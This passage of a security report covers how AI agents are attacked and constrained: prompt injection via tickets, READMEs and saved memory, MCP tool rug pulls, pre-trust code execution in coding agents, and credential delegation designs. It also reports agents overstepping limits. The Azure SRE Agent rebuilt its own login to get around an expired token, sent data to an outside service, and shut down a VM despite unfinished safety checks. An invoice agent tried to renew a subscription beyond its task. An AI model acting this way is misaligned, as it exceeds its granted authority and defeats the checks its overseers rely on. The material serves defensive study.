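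As first built, the shop's agent breaks both rules because it reads strangers' tickets, can open every account and can send data outside the shop. If its credential is limited to the ticket author's own account, the trifecta mostly disappears, but the agent still has all three properties under Meta's rule because the payment service is a sensitive system and a refund changes its state. Refunds would therefore still need a person or some other dependable check, which is the better result for a business that can lose money this way.

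Willison prefers Meta's rule overall, but he objected to its diagram, which labelled every pair "safe", because an agent that reads hostile input and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can only change things of no consequence, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend more on [B], so somebody has to decide correctly which systems matter.

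Meta says its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user approves a warning without reading it. The phishing exercise at Anthropic exposes another gap, because most designers would count a user's own prompt as trusted. A coding agent with sensitive access and a network connection could therefore have passed as a permitted [BC] design. Both rules also depend on an accurate inventory of what the agent can reach. Before the January disclosure, somebody checking Cowork might well have concluded that the allowlist had removed its means of sending data out.

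### Mapping and measuring the attack surface

An attacker can use more than private data and an outward channel. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), which systematises research from 2023 to 2025, classifies attacks on agents by entry point, goal and method.

The taxonomy lists eight entry points for an attacker. Some are text the agent reads, either directly or through a searchable document store, where an attacker can corrupt the indexing or influence the retrieval. The others are tools, cloud services, stored memory, messages between agents, and the supply chain of models and software. The taxonomy also lists seven attacker goals. Data theft, fraud and wasted resources are ends in themselves, while gaining privileges, establishing persistence and compromising the supply chain are mostly steps toward other goals. Subverting the agent's behaviour can be either.

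Five reference paths connect an attacker's entry points to goals. Two start with text, either a prompt or content the agent fetches, and end in a harmful tool call. A third starts from a poisoned document index, and a fourth passes from one agent to another. The fifth is the "cross-tool pivot", in which an attacker uses one tool to influence a second. For example, a code tool might write a file that later influences a file reader. Each step can look harmless alone, which makes the attack hard to detect.

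*SoK* also proposes metrics that a tester can calculate from an agent's logs and a diagram of the system. These five bear most directly on reach:

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Unsafe Action Rate | Test scenarios that trigger a policy violation ÷ all scenarios |
| Policy Adherence Rate | Actions that comply with policy ÷ all executed actions |
| Out-of-Role Action Rate | Actions that the agent's role does not allow ÷ all executed actions |
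| Privilege-Escalation Distance | Fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action |
| Cost-Exploit Susceptibility | Expected cost of the agent's actions over a set period under a given attack |

The same failures can produce very different rates depending on the denominator. Suppose the shop runs 100 test tickets, the agent takes ten actions on each, and five tickets each end in a forbidden refund. The Unsafe Action Rate, measured per ticket, is 5%, while the Policy Adherence Rate, measured per action, is 99.5%. The Out-of-Role Action Rate could still be zero, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's role.

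Privilege-Escalation Distance treats the system as a graph. A ticket reaches the model, the model's output reaches the harness, and the harness calls the payment service, so the distance is three. If the shop puts a classifier in front of the model, the distance becomes four. It is also four if the shop instead requires an employee to approve the payment, although a cleverly written ticket may get past the classifier but cannot be used to forge the approval. Dehghantanha counts every step equally unless the tester specifies otherwise, so the metric is useful for finding short routes but poor for comparing defences.

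### When an approved tool changes

Dehghantanha's distance also assumes that the graph stays fixed for each deployment, but tools change after approval. Security researchers call a hostile change a rug pull. In the version *MCP-38* (2026) describes, a server behaves harmlessly until it is trusted, then swaps its tool descriptions, alters its code or moves its endpoint to an attacker's machine. The taxonomy also notes that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

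*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change, using the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or endpoints. In 40.6%, a change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. In 4.2%, the endpoint had moved to a different host under the same name. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review at installation could be out of date the same day.

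Many of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and Kraishan thinks most of the moves to a new host were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does may not appear there. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host and a digest of each package, and warn the user if either changes. OpenAI would keep newly exposed actions disabled until the tool's owner has reviewed them, for example when an update lets a read-only connector write.

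Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time after approval. Anthropic treats remote tools outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and advises trying them on fake data first.

Pinning a tool's version doesn't guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their version pins stayed the same, three of them after a reinstall. The researchers propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test requests when the company approves the tool. Before later use, the system secretly sends a sample of those requests and refuses the tool if the responses no longer match. In a trial with an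 agent, this reduced the number of tasks corrupted by a substituted tool from 15 to 9 out of 16. The check can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while also copying the conversation to somebody else.

Even a tool that never changes can deliver hostile text. Anthropic's example is a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file, written by a stranger, into the model's context. Checking the connector's code doesn't catch this, because the attack is in the data. This route may be more common than hidden instructions in tool descriptions, since Kraishan's scanner found none of those in 14,353 servers, though it could have missed disguised ones. Anthropic uses a small, fast model to inspect tool results before they enter the context, although this check is still advisory. It accepts the delay because after a successful attack the log shows only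 an authorised call that worked.

### Three ways to isolate the agent

Anthropic uses three patterns for isolating its agents. Each leaves different things in reach.

| Pattern | Where code runs | What stays in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session | Session files, connected services and allowed domains |
| Sandbox with a human present (Claude Code) | The user's own machine | Readable files, the workspace for writing, and whatever the user approves |
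| Sealed virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | A separate operating system on the user's desktop | The mounted folders, allowed domains and any connectors the user adds |

The temporary container keeps the agent away from the user's computer but gives it no lasting workspace. Anthropic calls the remaining potential for harm minimal. However, Rehberger's attack happened in this setting and did not need the user's computer. It took private data from past chats, which Claude could access, and sent the data out through an allowed domain.

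Claude Code has to work on a developer's own files, so its sandbox permits reading, confines writing to the workspace and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. A process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get a command to run without them. The design relies on a user who can read shell commands, though less than it did. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison notes that Anthropic has made the classifier-based auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans.

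Some attacks on Claude Code took effect before the user could decide whether to trust a folder. A repository could include a settings file with a command to run at startup, and Claude Code read that file before showing the trust prompt. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to process such files only after the user answers.

Cowork's users often cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that does not depend on their judgment. Cowork uses a virtual machine that can access only the folders that the user or the product mounts, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The software must resolve shortcuts between folders before it checks a path, because a shortcut inside an approved folder could otherwise lead outside it.

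The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran everything inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, and no outside process could grant an exception. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop out and kept code execution inside, a change it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to reach programs on the host. Those servers now run like any other software the user installs, so a list of what Cowork can reach has to count them separately from the virtual machine. Companies' endpoint monitoring software cannot see what the agent does inside the virtual machine. Administrators cannot watch the agent live and have to rely on event logs exported afterwards.

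## Whose permissions does an agent act with?

The shop's support agent can look up customer accounts. The credential it uses determines whether it can open one customer's record or every customer's. The agent usually gets that credential from a logged-in employee, an account that several programs share, or another agent.

### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a review of recent research, define four terms that everyday speech runs together.

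- Authority is the range of resources that a person or program may access and the effects it may produce.
- A permission is a single rule in a policy that allows a specific operation, such as reading an order.
- A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for one task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.
- An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant.

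In the shop, an employee has authority to settle complaints, and the payment service has a permission on file that lets the agent issue refunds. The employee makes a grant by telling the agent to deal with one ticket, and gives an approval by saying yes to a refund above 50 dollars. The payment service can check the permission because it is a setting in its own system. The grant may exist only as a sentence the employee typed, which the payment service has no access to.

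A valid permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant needs read access to company records to prepare a report. Sending those records to an outside analysis service discloses them to another company and needs a separate permission, as does passing the draft to a second agent for review. Before sending out the finished report, the assistant must also meet conditions on its content, its recipient and any approval. Even a single tool call can involve many parties. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists a user, a host, clients, servers, authorisation servers and the systems behind them.

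Information that the agent finds during a task can help it choose within a grant, but cannot enlarge the grant. Suppose the assistant may send its report to the contact at a partner company. It can use a trusted directory to establish that the contact is Alice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would require more authority, which must come from someone entitled to extend the grant. This holds even if a source can only answer "yes" or "no". When the assistant checks whether a draft is approved for release, such an answer conveys very little information, but a "yes" could lead the assistant to send confidential data outside the company.

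### Five routes to access

The table compares the usual ways an agent gets access. The entries are typical, and a particular product may record more or revoke less.

| Route | What the agent inherits | Who appears in the logs | What revocation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's session | Everything the user can do in that session | The user | The agent and the user's own work in that session |
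| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The account | Every agent and program that uses it |
| A stored key | Whatever the key opens | The key or its registered owner | Every copy of the key, once the issuer cancels it |
| A parent agent | The parent's access, unless something narrows it | The parent, if the two share an identity | Both agents if they share an identity; otherwise the child may carry on |
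| The agent's own identity | The permissions assigned to that agent | The agent, and the user only if the system records both | That agent alone |

Letting an agent use a person's session is easy, but it makes the agent's actions hard to investigate afterwards. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that calls a customer database with an employee's OAuth token. (OAuth is the standard that lets one application act in a user's account on another without the user's password.) An injected prompt makes the agent export the customer list at two in the morning. The company's security logs show what looks like a legitimate export by the employee, with no field recording that a machine ran it unattended.

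With a shared service account, the logs don't even show which employee was involved. All four hundred of the shop's daily lookups would appear under one name, whoever wrote the tickets. Disabling the account during an investigation might also stop a sales report that depends on it.

Another weakness of stored keys is that anyone who obtains a copy can use it, which Anthropic's phishing exercise exploited. An early draft on agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes unchanging API keys as "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*.

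When one agent starts another, the second may take on the first one's identity. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026) reports that sub-agents in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent do this, although an administrator can set each to work autonomously or under review. Giving sub-agents separate credentials lets people tell them apart but complicates revocation. A research system called VERA records delegations as a graph. If someone withdraws one delegation, an agent that several others share keeps its access only while another valid path leads to it.

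Some vendors now assign identities to agents automatically. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, gives each new agent an identity in the company's Entra directory, with no way to opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*.

Revocation has limits on every route. Zhou and Zhang point out that cutting off a data source prevents further reads but does not remove copies the workflow has already stored. A request that has reached another service may go ahead unless that service can cancel it. Nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. Revoking a credential also leaves the agent running, so responders need a separate way to stop it.

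### The invoice agent as a confused deputy

OpenAI's invoice agent tried to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription so it could keep processing invoices. Suppose its permission to pay came from a finance account that covered every approved vendor, while its task covered only a batch of approved invoices. The payment service would receive a valid credential, an approved vendor and an amount within the limit. It would pay, because the request would not identify the task the money was for. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way, because the operating system could not determine whose authority a permitted write relied on.

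Nobody misdirected the invoice agent, however, so a filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing to remove.

Hardy's remedy still applies. Each approved invoice could come with a right to pay only that invoice. The agent could then pay the whole batch but would have no right it could use for a new contract.

The agent might also have kept the work going without any new authority, for example by warning the employee who manages the subscription. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with this choice between plans. They write Π_q(g) for the plans that achieve goal g to an acceptable quality q, A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires, and G for the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for

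π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

or in words, a good enough plan that needs nothing beyond the grant. If it finds none, it can propose a larger grant, negotiate a smaller result or ask for clarification. Trimming permissions after the agent has settled on a plan is less effective, because every permission may be essential to a plan that was needlessly intrusive in the first place.

The formula helps only if G describes the task. If the company sets G to everything the payment credential allows, the renewal passes.

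### Credentials that last as long as the task

OpenAI's guide proposes a sequence that brings the task into the credential.

1. An employee asks for some work, and the system creates a task token. The token records the permitted purpose and scope, and ties them to both the employee and the agent's runtime, meaning the particular running software that does the work.
2. When the agent needs a company system, its harness exchanges the task token for a narrower, short-lived credential meant for one resource and one action. The issuing service can refuse at this point, before the agent has touched anything.
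3. The resource checks the request when it arrives, comparing it with the task's scope, current policy and any approval the action requires.
4. The temporary access expires when the task ends.

The invoice agent's payment credential could be limited to the invoices in the batch. The payment service would look for a matching invoice number, and the renewal would not have one.

The check in step 3 matters even though the credential is fresh, because a valid credential doesn't show what has happened since the exchange. Zhou and Zhang note that another agent may have spent the whole sum allowed for the task, an earlier attempt at the same payment may have gone through, or someone may have withdrawn the grant.

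OpenAI also says the logs should connect the person who started the task with the runtime, the action and its effect. It identifies an agent by the combination of its software, runtime and task, and often the client program and session. After an incident, a company could then trace a payment to the employee whose request led to it and the version of the agent that made it.

Most of this depends on step 2 preserving the limits that the user set. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail. The mail service validates the credential without error and delivers the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

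α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) contains every effect they allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. The implementation must therefore make possible only what the user allowed. Software can check this automatically under strict conditions, including that each tool's description covers all its possible effects. Published tools often change after approval, so somebody would have to keep those descriptions up to date.

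### How far the standards have got

OAuth token exchange, a standard from January 2020, already covers part of the exchange in step 2. A single token can identify both the person who delegated the work and the program acting for them. It can also record a chain of programs. But Muruaga notes that the standard does not calculate how access should narrow from one program to the next, or take account of what an agent has already done.

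*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to apply existing standards to agents without defining new protocols. It draws on OAuth and on the work of WIMSE, an IETF group concerned with identities for running software. OpenAI's guide, published in August, describes the text as an individual draft, but by September WIMSE had adopted it and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group is still developing that version, which is not an IETF standard.

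A proposal with less standing, *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), has authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. It would let an outside service decide once to trust a platform that hosts agents. The platform would then vouch for each agent by a permanent identifier, so nobody would have to register new agents one by one. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not the harder case of access on behalf of a user. According to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026), the IETF's OAuth group spent a series of meetings in September on the more basic question of whether the standard's old assumptions hold when software acts with less human involvement.

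NIST is at an earlier stage and is publishing a series of blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The posts do not have the standing of a formal publication such as *Zero Trust Architecture*.

### Carrying limits down a chain of agents

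Agents can together exceed a user's limit even when each stays within its own permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. To prevent this, each purchasing agent would have to check a shared record and reserve the item there in one indivisible step before buying it.

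Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* design keeps a record of this kind for a whole session. Software outside the model creates and signs it when the task begins, and a gateway consults it before every tool call. The record gives each agent a scope with four parts: the permitted resources R, action types A and classes of data D, and a set X of pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the new agent receives

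S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The agent can use only what both scopes permit, and the bans in either scope apply to it. Budgets for things like irreversible effects and computing cost also pass down the chain, minus whatever earlier agents have used. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the harm an agent can do cannot grow from one agent to the next. It can stay the same, though, so a company that gives every role the same broad scope satisfies the theorem but gains little protection.

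The gateway allows a call only if it passes six checks:

- the caller has a verified identity in the chain;
- the action fits the scope and budgets and does not complete a banned combination;
- the request belongs to this task and has not been replayed from another;
- a high-impact action comes with a single-use approval for that exact action;
- the evidence log is available to record the action;
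- the action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

Ordinary access control checks each request separately, so it can miss a theft made up of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The banned combinations address this weakness. An attacker could avoid a banned pair by adding a step, such as copying the file somewhere first, so the design can also ban longer sequences.

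The shop's agent reads customer records and emails customers all day, so banning that pair of actions under this scheme would stop its work. Muruaga allows a banned pair if the declared purpose explicitly authorises both actions. That exception would let the agent work, but it would remove the ban's protection. A credential limited to one customer's account would protect the other customers better.

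To test the design against an already compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. The test covered 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging software. Two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, supplied fixed lists of malicious calls. Every attack in those lists counts as successful without the gateway, so their baseline attack success rate is 100%.

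| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
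| ASB, stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |

The zero results depend on a complete list of bans. When Muruaga removed one banned pair from the list for InjecAgent, data theft succeeded in 39.9% of cases. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got past the gateway. Four deleted files because the list didn't ban reading followed by deleting. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

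The 60.4% consists of single harmful actions within the agent's scope. The invoice agent's renewal would be one of these, because the agent is allowed to make payments and to pay that vendor. Only the last check could stop it, and only if the declared purpose named particular invoices.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo combinations, the gateway reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. The checks took under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an idle laptop-class processor.

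Progent, a research system that applies written policies to individual tool calls, also stopped every attack in a comparison that Muruaga ran, and its users' tasks succeeded 1.6 points more often. The comparison gives no reason to prefer Muruaga's more elaborate design. That design's distinctive claim is about chains of agents, and the evidence for it is 99 scenarios run on Muruaga's own implementation, all with the expected outcome. Muruaga also designed the adaptive attacks. One of them succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and the simulated attacker does not spread its calls over many turns or adjust after refusals.

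### Removing credentials from the Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), written by two Microsoft engineers, describes what went wrong with earlier versions. In one test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. In another, it had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a password or key in a customer's code, repeated it in its investigation report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it.

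None of the four failures involved an attacker, and the fourth did not involve a stolen or leaked credential. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled one it remembered.

Microsoft responded by separating the harness from the agent's code. Reasoning and orchestration stay in a trusted runtime, while the code runs in a small virtual machine that cannot read the harness's files. When programs in that machine need to log in to other systems, they request a credential as before, but receive an opaque handle that works only at Microsoft's outgoing proxy. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, the authorised destination and the approved operation, and that it has not already been used. It then puts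 a real, short-lived credential into the outgoing request.

A handle for one GitHub repository does not work for another, so it grants much narrower access than a list of allowed domains. It also resembles Hardy's capability, since it both identifies the thing to be changed and grants the right to change it. An agent would gain nothing useful by copying the handle.

Secrets can still reach the agent as ordinary data, for instance when a command returns a requested key. Microsoft is piloting a filter to remove secrets from the output before the model reads it. The handles would not have protected the virtual machine either, because the agent had valid access and misused it. Mehta and Agarwal say a person currently has to approve every change.

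Because a team shares one agent, a user with few permissions might act with the agent's broader ones. Microsoft therefore uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials are present before the model starts reasoning. Its stated rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it.

Microsoft's product documentation describes a looser arrangement. According to its permissions page, the agent first tries its own managed identity. If that identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask to use a person's, and only an administrator of the agent can approve the request. The security overview adds that the system does not keep the person's credentials afterwards. The caller's own rights in Azure matter only when the agent's fall short, so preventing callers from using the agent to exceed those rights depends on the roles that control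 who can direct it.

Mehta and Agarwal give no failure rates from before and after the redesign, so their account is better evidence of how agents misuse credentials than of how much the new design helps. They also report that the agent could still perform a blocked action through a different execution channel, a gap they later closed.

### An identity of its own, or an extension of the user?

OpenAI wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any employee's, even when it works for one person. A company can then see what its agent did and disable it without locking anyone out. But an agent that serves many people needs permissions wide enough for all of them. If the shop's agent can open every account, it could send a customer's address to a stranger, and its separate identity would help the shop trace the leak but not prevent it.

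An agent that acts with its user's permissions cannot do anything the user isn't allowed to do. A trainee who may not see order histories, for example, cannot get them through the agent. But most employees have far more permissions than any one task requires, and the agent receives all of them. Incident responders also can't distinguish the user's actions from the agent's.

The two models can be combined. Darinor cites a 2025 paper by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, that favours delegation over impersonation. With delegation, the agent acts under its own name with authority from a named person. A service could then allow only what the agent's permissions, the user's permissions and the task all permit. In principle this is the best design, because each limit covers a weakness in the others. It works only if the service at the end of the chain reads both identities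 and applies all three limits, and Darinor says that nobody yet enforces the delegation chain. Microsoft's documented fallback is weaker, since either the agent's permissions or the administrator's can be enough to allow an action.

Naming the user everywhere also reduces privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If the shop's agent included an employee's identity in each parcel query, the delivery company could learn who handled which complaint.

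When work starts on a schedule, no user is present whose permissions could limit the agent, so the agent needs its own identity and narrow permissions. Customers write to the shop's agent, and a sender's name on an email does not prove who wrote it. A credential limited to the ticket author's account therefore protects other customers only if the shop has verified who the author is, for example by having customers log in before they open a ticket.

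## How does the surrounding workflow expose or protect the system?

Even with the same model, tools and credentials, the shop's agent is easier to attack when anybody can email it a ticket and nobody reads its replies before they are sent than when customers have to log in and an employee reads each reply first.

A coding agent can be more exposed in an automated workflow than on a developer's laptop. According to *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026), Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start the MCP servers that a project defines once the developer agrees to trust the project's folder. On a laptop, a malicious project can therefore run its code after a single keypress. Continuous-integration runners, which automatically build and test proposed code changes, run that code without any keypress because no one is present to be asked for approval.

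### What starts the agent

The trigger determines who can start an agent and whether anyone is watching. Any stranger with an email address can start the shop's agent. A coding agent may start running commands as soon as a developer launches it in a folder. Claude Code prompts the developer at launch to confirm that they trust the folder, because a project's settings can run commands.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Two security companies have published details of flaws from this period, Check Point in *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) and Sonar in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* (Nizry).

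| What the project's files set | What Claude Code did | Anthropic's fix | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hook, which is a command that runs at a set event such as the start of a session | Ran it once the user accepted the trust prompt, with no further request | A fuller warning (August 2025) | Donenfeld and Vanunu |
| Automatic approval of the project's own MCP servers | Ran their start-up commands before the user could read the prompt | No server starts before approval (September 2025) | Donenfeld and Vanunu |
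| The address that receives Claude Code's requests | Sent the user's API key there before the user answered | No requests before approval (December 2025) | Donenfeld and Vanunu |
| A helper command in the settings of Git, the program that tracks code changes | Started Git, which ran the command, before the prompt | Git commands wait for approval (December 2025) | Nizry |
| A script for fetching an API key, or certain hooks | Ran them before the prompt | Project settings wait for approval (December 2025) | Nizry |

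Donenfeld and Vanunu's hook ran after the developer had accepted the prompt, so the order of steps was not the problem, but the developer did not know what they had agreed to. The prompt said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and Donenfeld and Vanunu expected another request before any command ran.

The Git flaw took two attempts to fix. Git has a setting that names a command for finding changed files, and a project can set it. Claude Code ran "git status" at start-up, which made Git run whatever command the project named. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running "git status" before the prompt, but Nizry then found that it still ran five other Git commands at that stage. One of them listed past changes, and a project could make it check signatures with a program the attacker chose.

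The general fix is to wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

Software keeps breaking this simple rule. In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) recorded that Claude Code had used a project's settings to decide whether to show the trust prompt. Those settings could select the mode that bypasses permission checks, which kept the prompt from appearing. In September, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents, all exploitable through Git settings. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the attacker's command ran before the trust prompt in Claude Code and before the user had logged in to Qwen Code. The editor VS Code had fixed this kind of vulnerability in 2021. In Claude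 Code, it was fixed but returned in June 2026, and a second way to exploit it was still open on 1 September, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026).

Git does not copy the dangerous settings file when a developer clones a repository, so this attack works only if the developer gets the project as a zip file or shared folder. Heaton warns against getting projects this way.

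Vendors disagree about how much a "yes" to the trust prompt covers. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticises Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI for letting approvals persist. OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Google called the behaviour intended. According to Mascellino's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (2026), Cursor also closed a report as informative, although within three days it fixed the code path that ran commands before the prompt. Sources can also disagree about the facts. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that exploiting a flaw in its Amazon Q coding assistant required the user to trust the workspace, while Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* found no trust check in the extension it examined.

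Mindgard has the stronger argument about persistence, because a project's files can change with every update. Attackers already use these files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm, Miasma, that planted the same malicious program in the configuration of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor.

### What enters the context

The start-up flaws did not require the model to make a mistake. Once the model is running, the workflow also determines whose text it reads. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler proposed that a model deserves trust "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". The shop's model deserves as much trust as the developer while its context holds only the developer's instructions, but once it receives a ticket, it deserves only as much as the stranger who wrote it.

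Brauchler proposes changing what the agent can do as its context changes. In his example, the agent can restart a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. Software outside the model withdraws the more dangerous functions when a user's prompt is added to the developer's, and again when data that an attacker may have written enters the context. A model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read or write sensitive resources.

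This rule, applied literally, would stop the shop's agent from working, because every task begins with a stranger's ticket. Brauchler suggests splitting such work between two models. For example, when a shopper asks for a raincoat, a model with no privileges reads the product reviews, which anyone could have written, and passes back only an identifier, such as coat 33. The model that can make purchases never sees the reviews, and the shopper confirms the order.

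A product number cannot carry a hidden instruction, but it can still be the wrong one, because fake reviews may have promoted the coat. The shop could have an unprivileged model reduce each ticket to an order number and one of five complaint types, which would keep planted instructions away from the refund tool. The shop would still treat a customer who lies about a missing parcel as it did before. Brauchler gives no measurements of how well the split works or how much useful detail it loses.

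### What persists between sessions

Withdrawing functions works only if the software tracks where each piece of text came from, and an agent can lose that information when it saves text to memory. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory, its project instructions or the working files of a scheduled agent is loaded again every time the agent starts. Suppose an attacker uses a ticket to get the shop's agent to save a note that customers who quote a certain code have pre-approved refunds. The note remains after the ticket closes. A week later the attacker opens a harmless-looking ticket that quotes the code, and a filter that checks only new tickets misses the attack because the injection is in the saved note.

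Poisoned memory is hard to detect because it looks like legitimate institutional knowledge, as Liu notes in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau. Liu recommends logging every write to memory, recording where retrieved knowledge came from, periodically comparing memory with a trusted copy, and having the people responsible for a subject review changes to the agent's instructions about it. Anthropic expects classifiers that inspect saved material at the start of a session to become more common, but these would be advisory.

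Long sessions raise a similar problem. When the context grows too large, the harness replaces part of it with a summary (compaction). Liu is mainly concerned that investigators may later be unable to establish why the agent acted as it did. People cannot read some summaries, including the encoded ones from OpenAI's Responses API. A summary may also drop the markers that separated a customer's words from the shop's.

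### What one agent hands to another

Agents often pass work to sub-agents, which can improve security. A sub-agent can read a hostile document and return a few structured facts, so the main agent never sees the original. But Anthropic points out that a harness may then treat the sub-agent's output as more trustworthy than a raw tool result because it came from one of the system's own agents.

In the shop, a sub-agent might read a customer's attached letter and report that a manager has approved an exception. If the letter is the only evidence, the claim of approval comes from the customer. Under Brauchler's principle, the sub-agent's summary should keep the letter's trust level, however many agents have handled it. Restricting what a sub-agent can return also helps. Brauchler would allow numbers and choices from a fixed list, since free text can pass instructions along. This limit is separate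 from which permissions the sub-agent inherits.

### What runs on the agent's output

An agent's output can cause harm even when the agent has no dangerous tool. Removing the shop's refund tool, for example, would not stop a nightly job from paying every refund the agent had marked as agreed.

Brauchler maps such routes with a grid. One side lists the sources of text that reach the model, such as account descriptions and stored documents, and the other lists the sinks, which use the model's output. Each cell names the possible harm. A chat window that displays formatted text can leak the conversation, for example through an image link. A program that writes internal settings can give the model far more power than intended. A cell is dangerous when an attacker can write to the source and benefits from reaching the sink.

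Ordinary mistakes also accumulate when steps run automatically. Liu calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a chain of 500 less than 1%. An employee who reads the drafts can catch mistakes before they carry into later steps.

### Making steps happen in order

The most direct way to protect a sequence of steps is to write it into code. Liu distinguishes pipelines, in which a developer fixes the steps and code calls the model at certain points, from agents that choose their own steps. Many products combine the two. The shop could fix the order of login, account lookup, draft and review, and leave only the drafting to the model.

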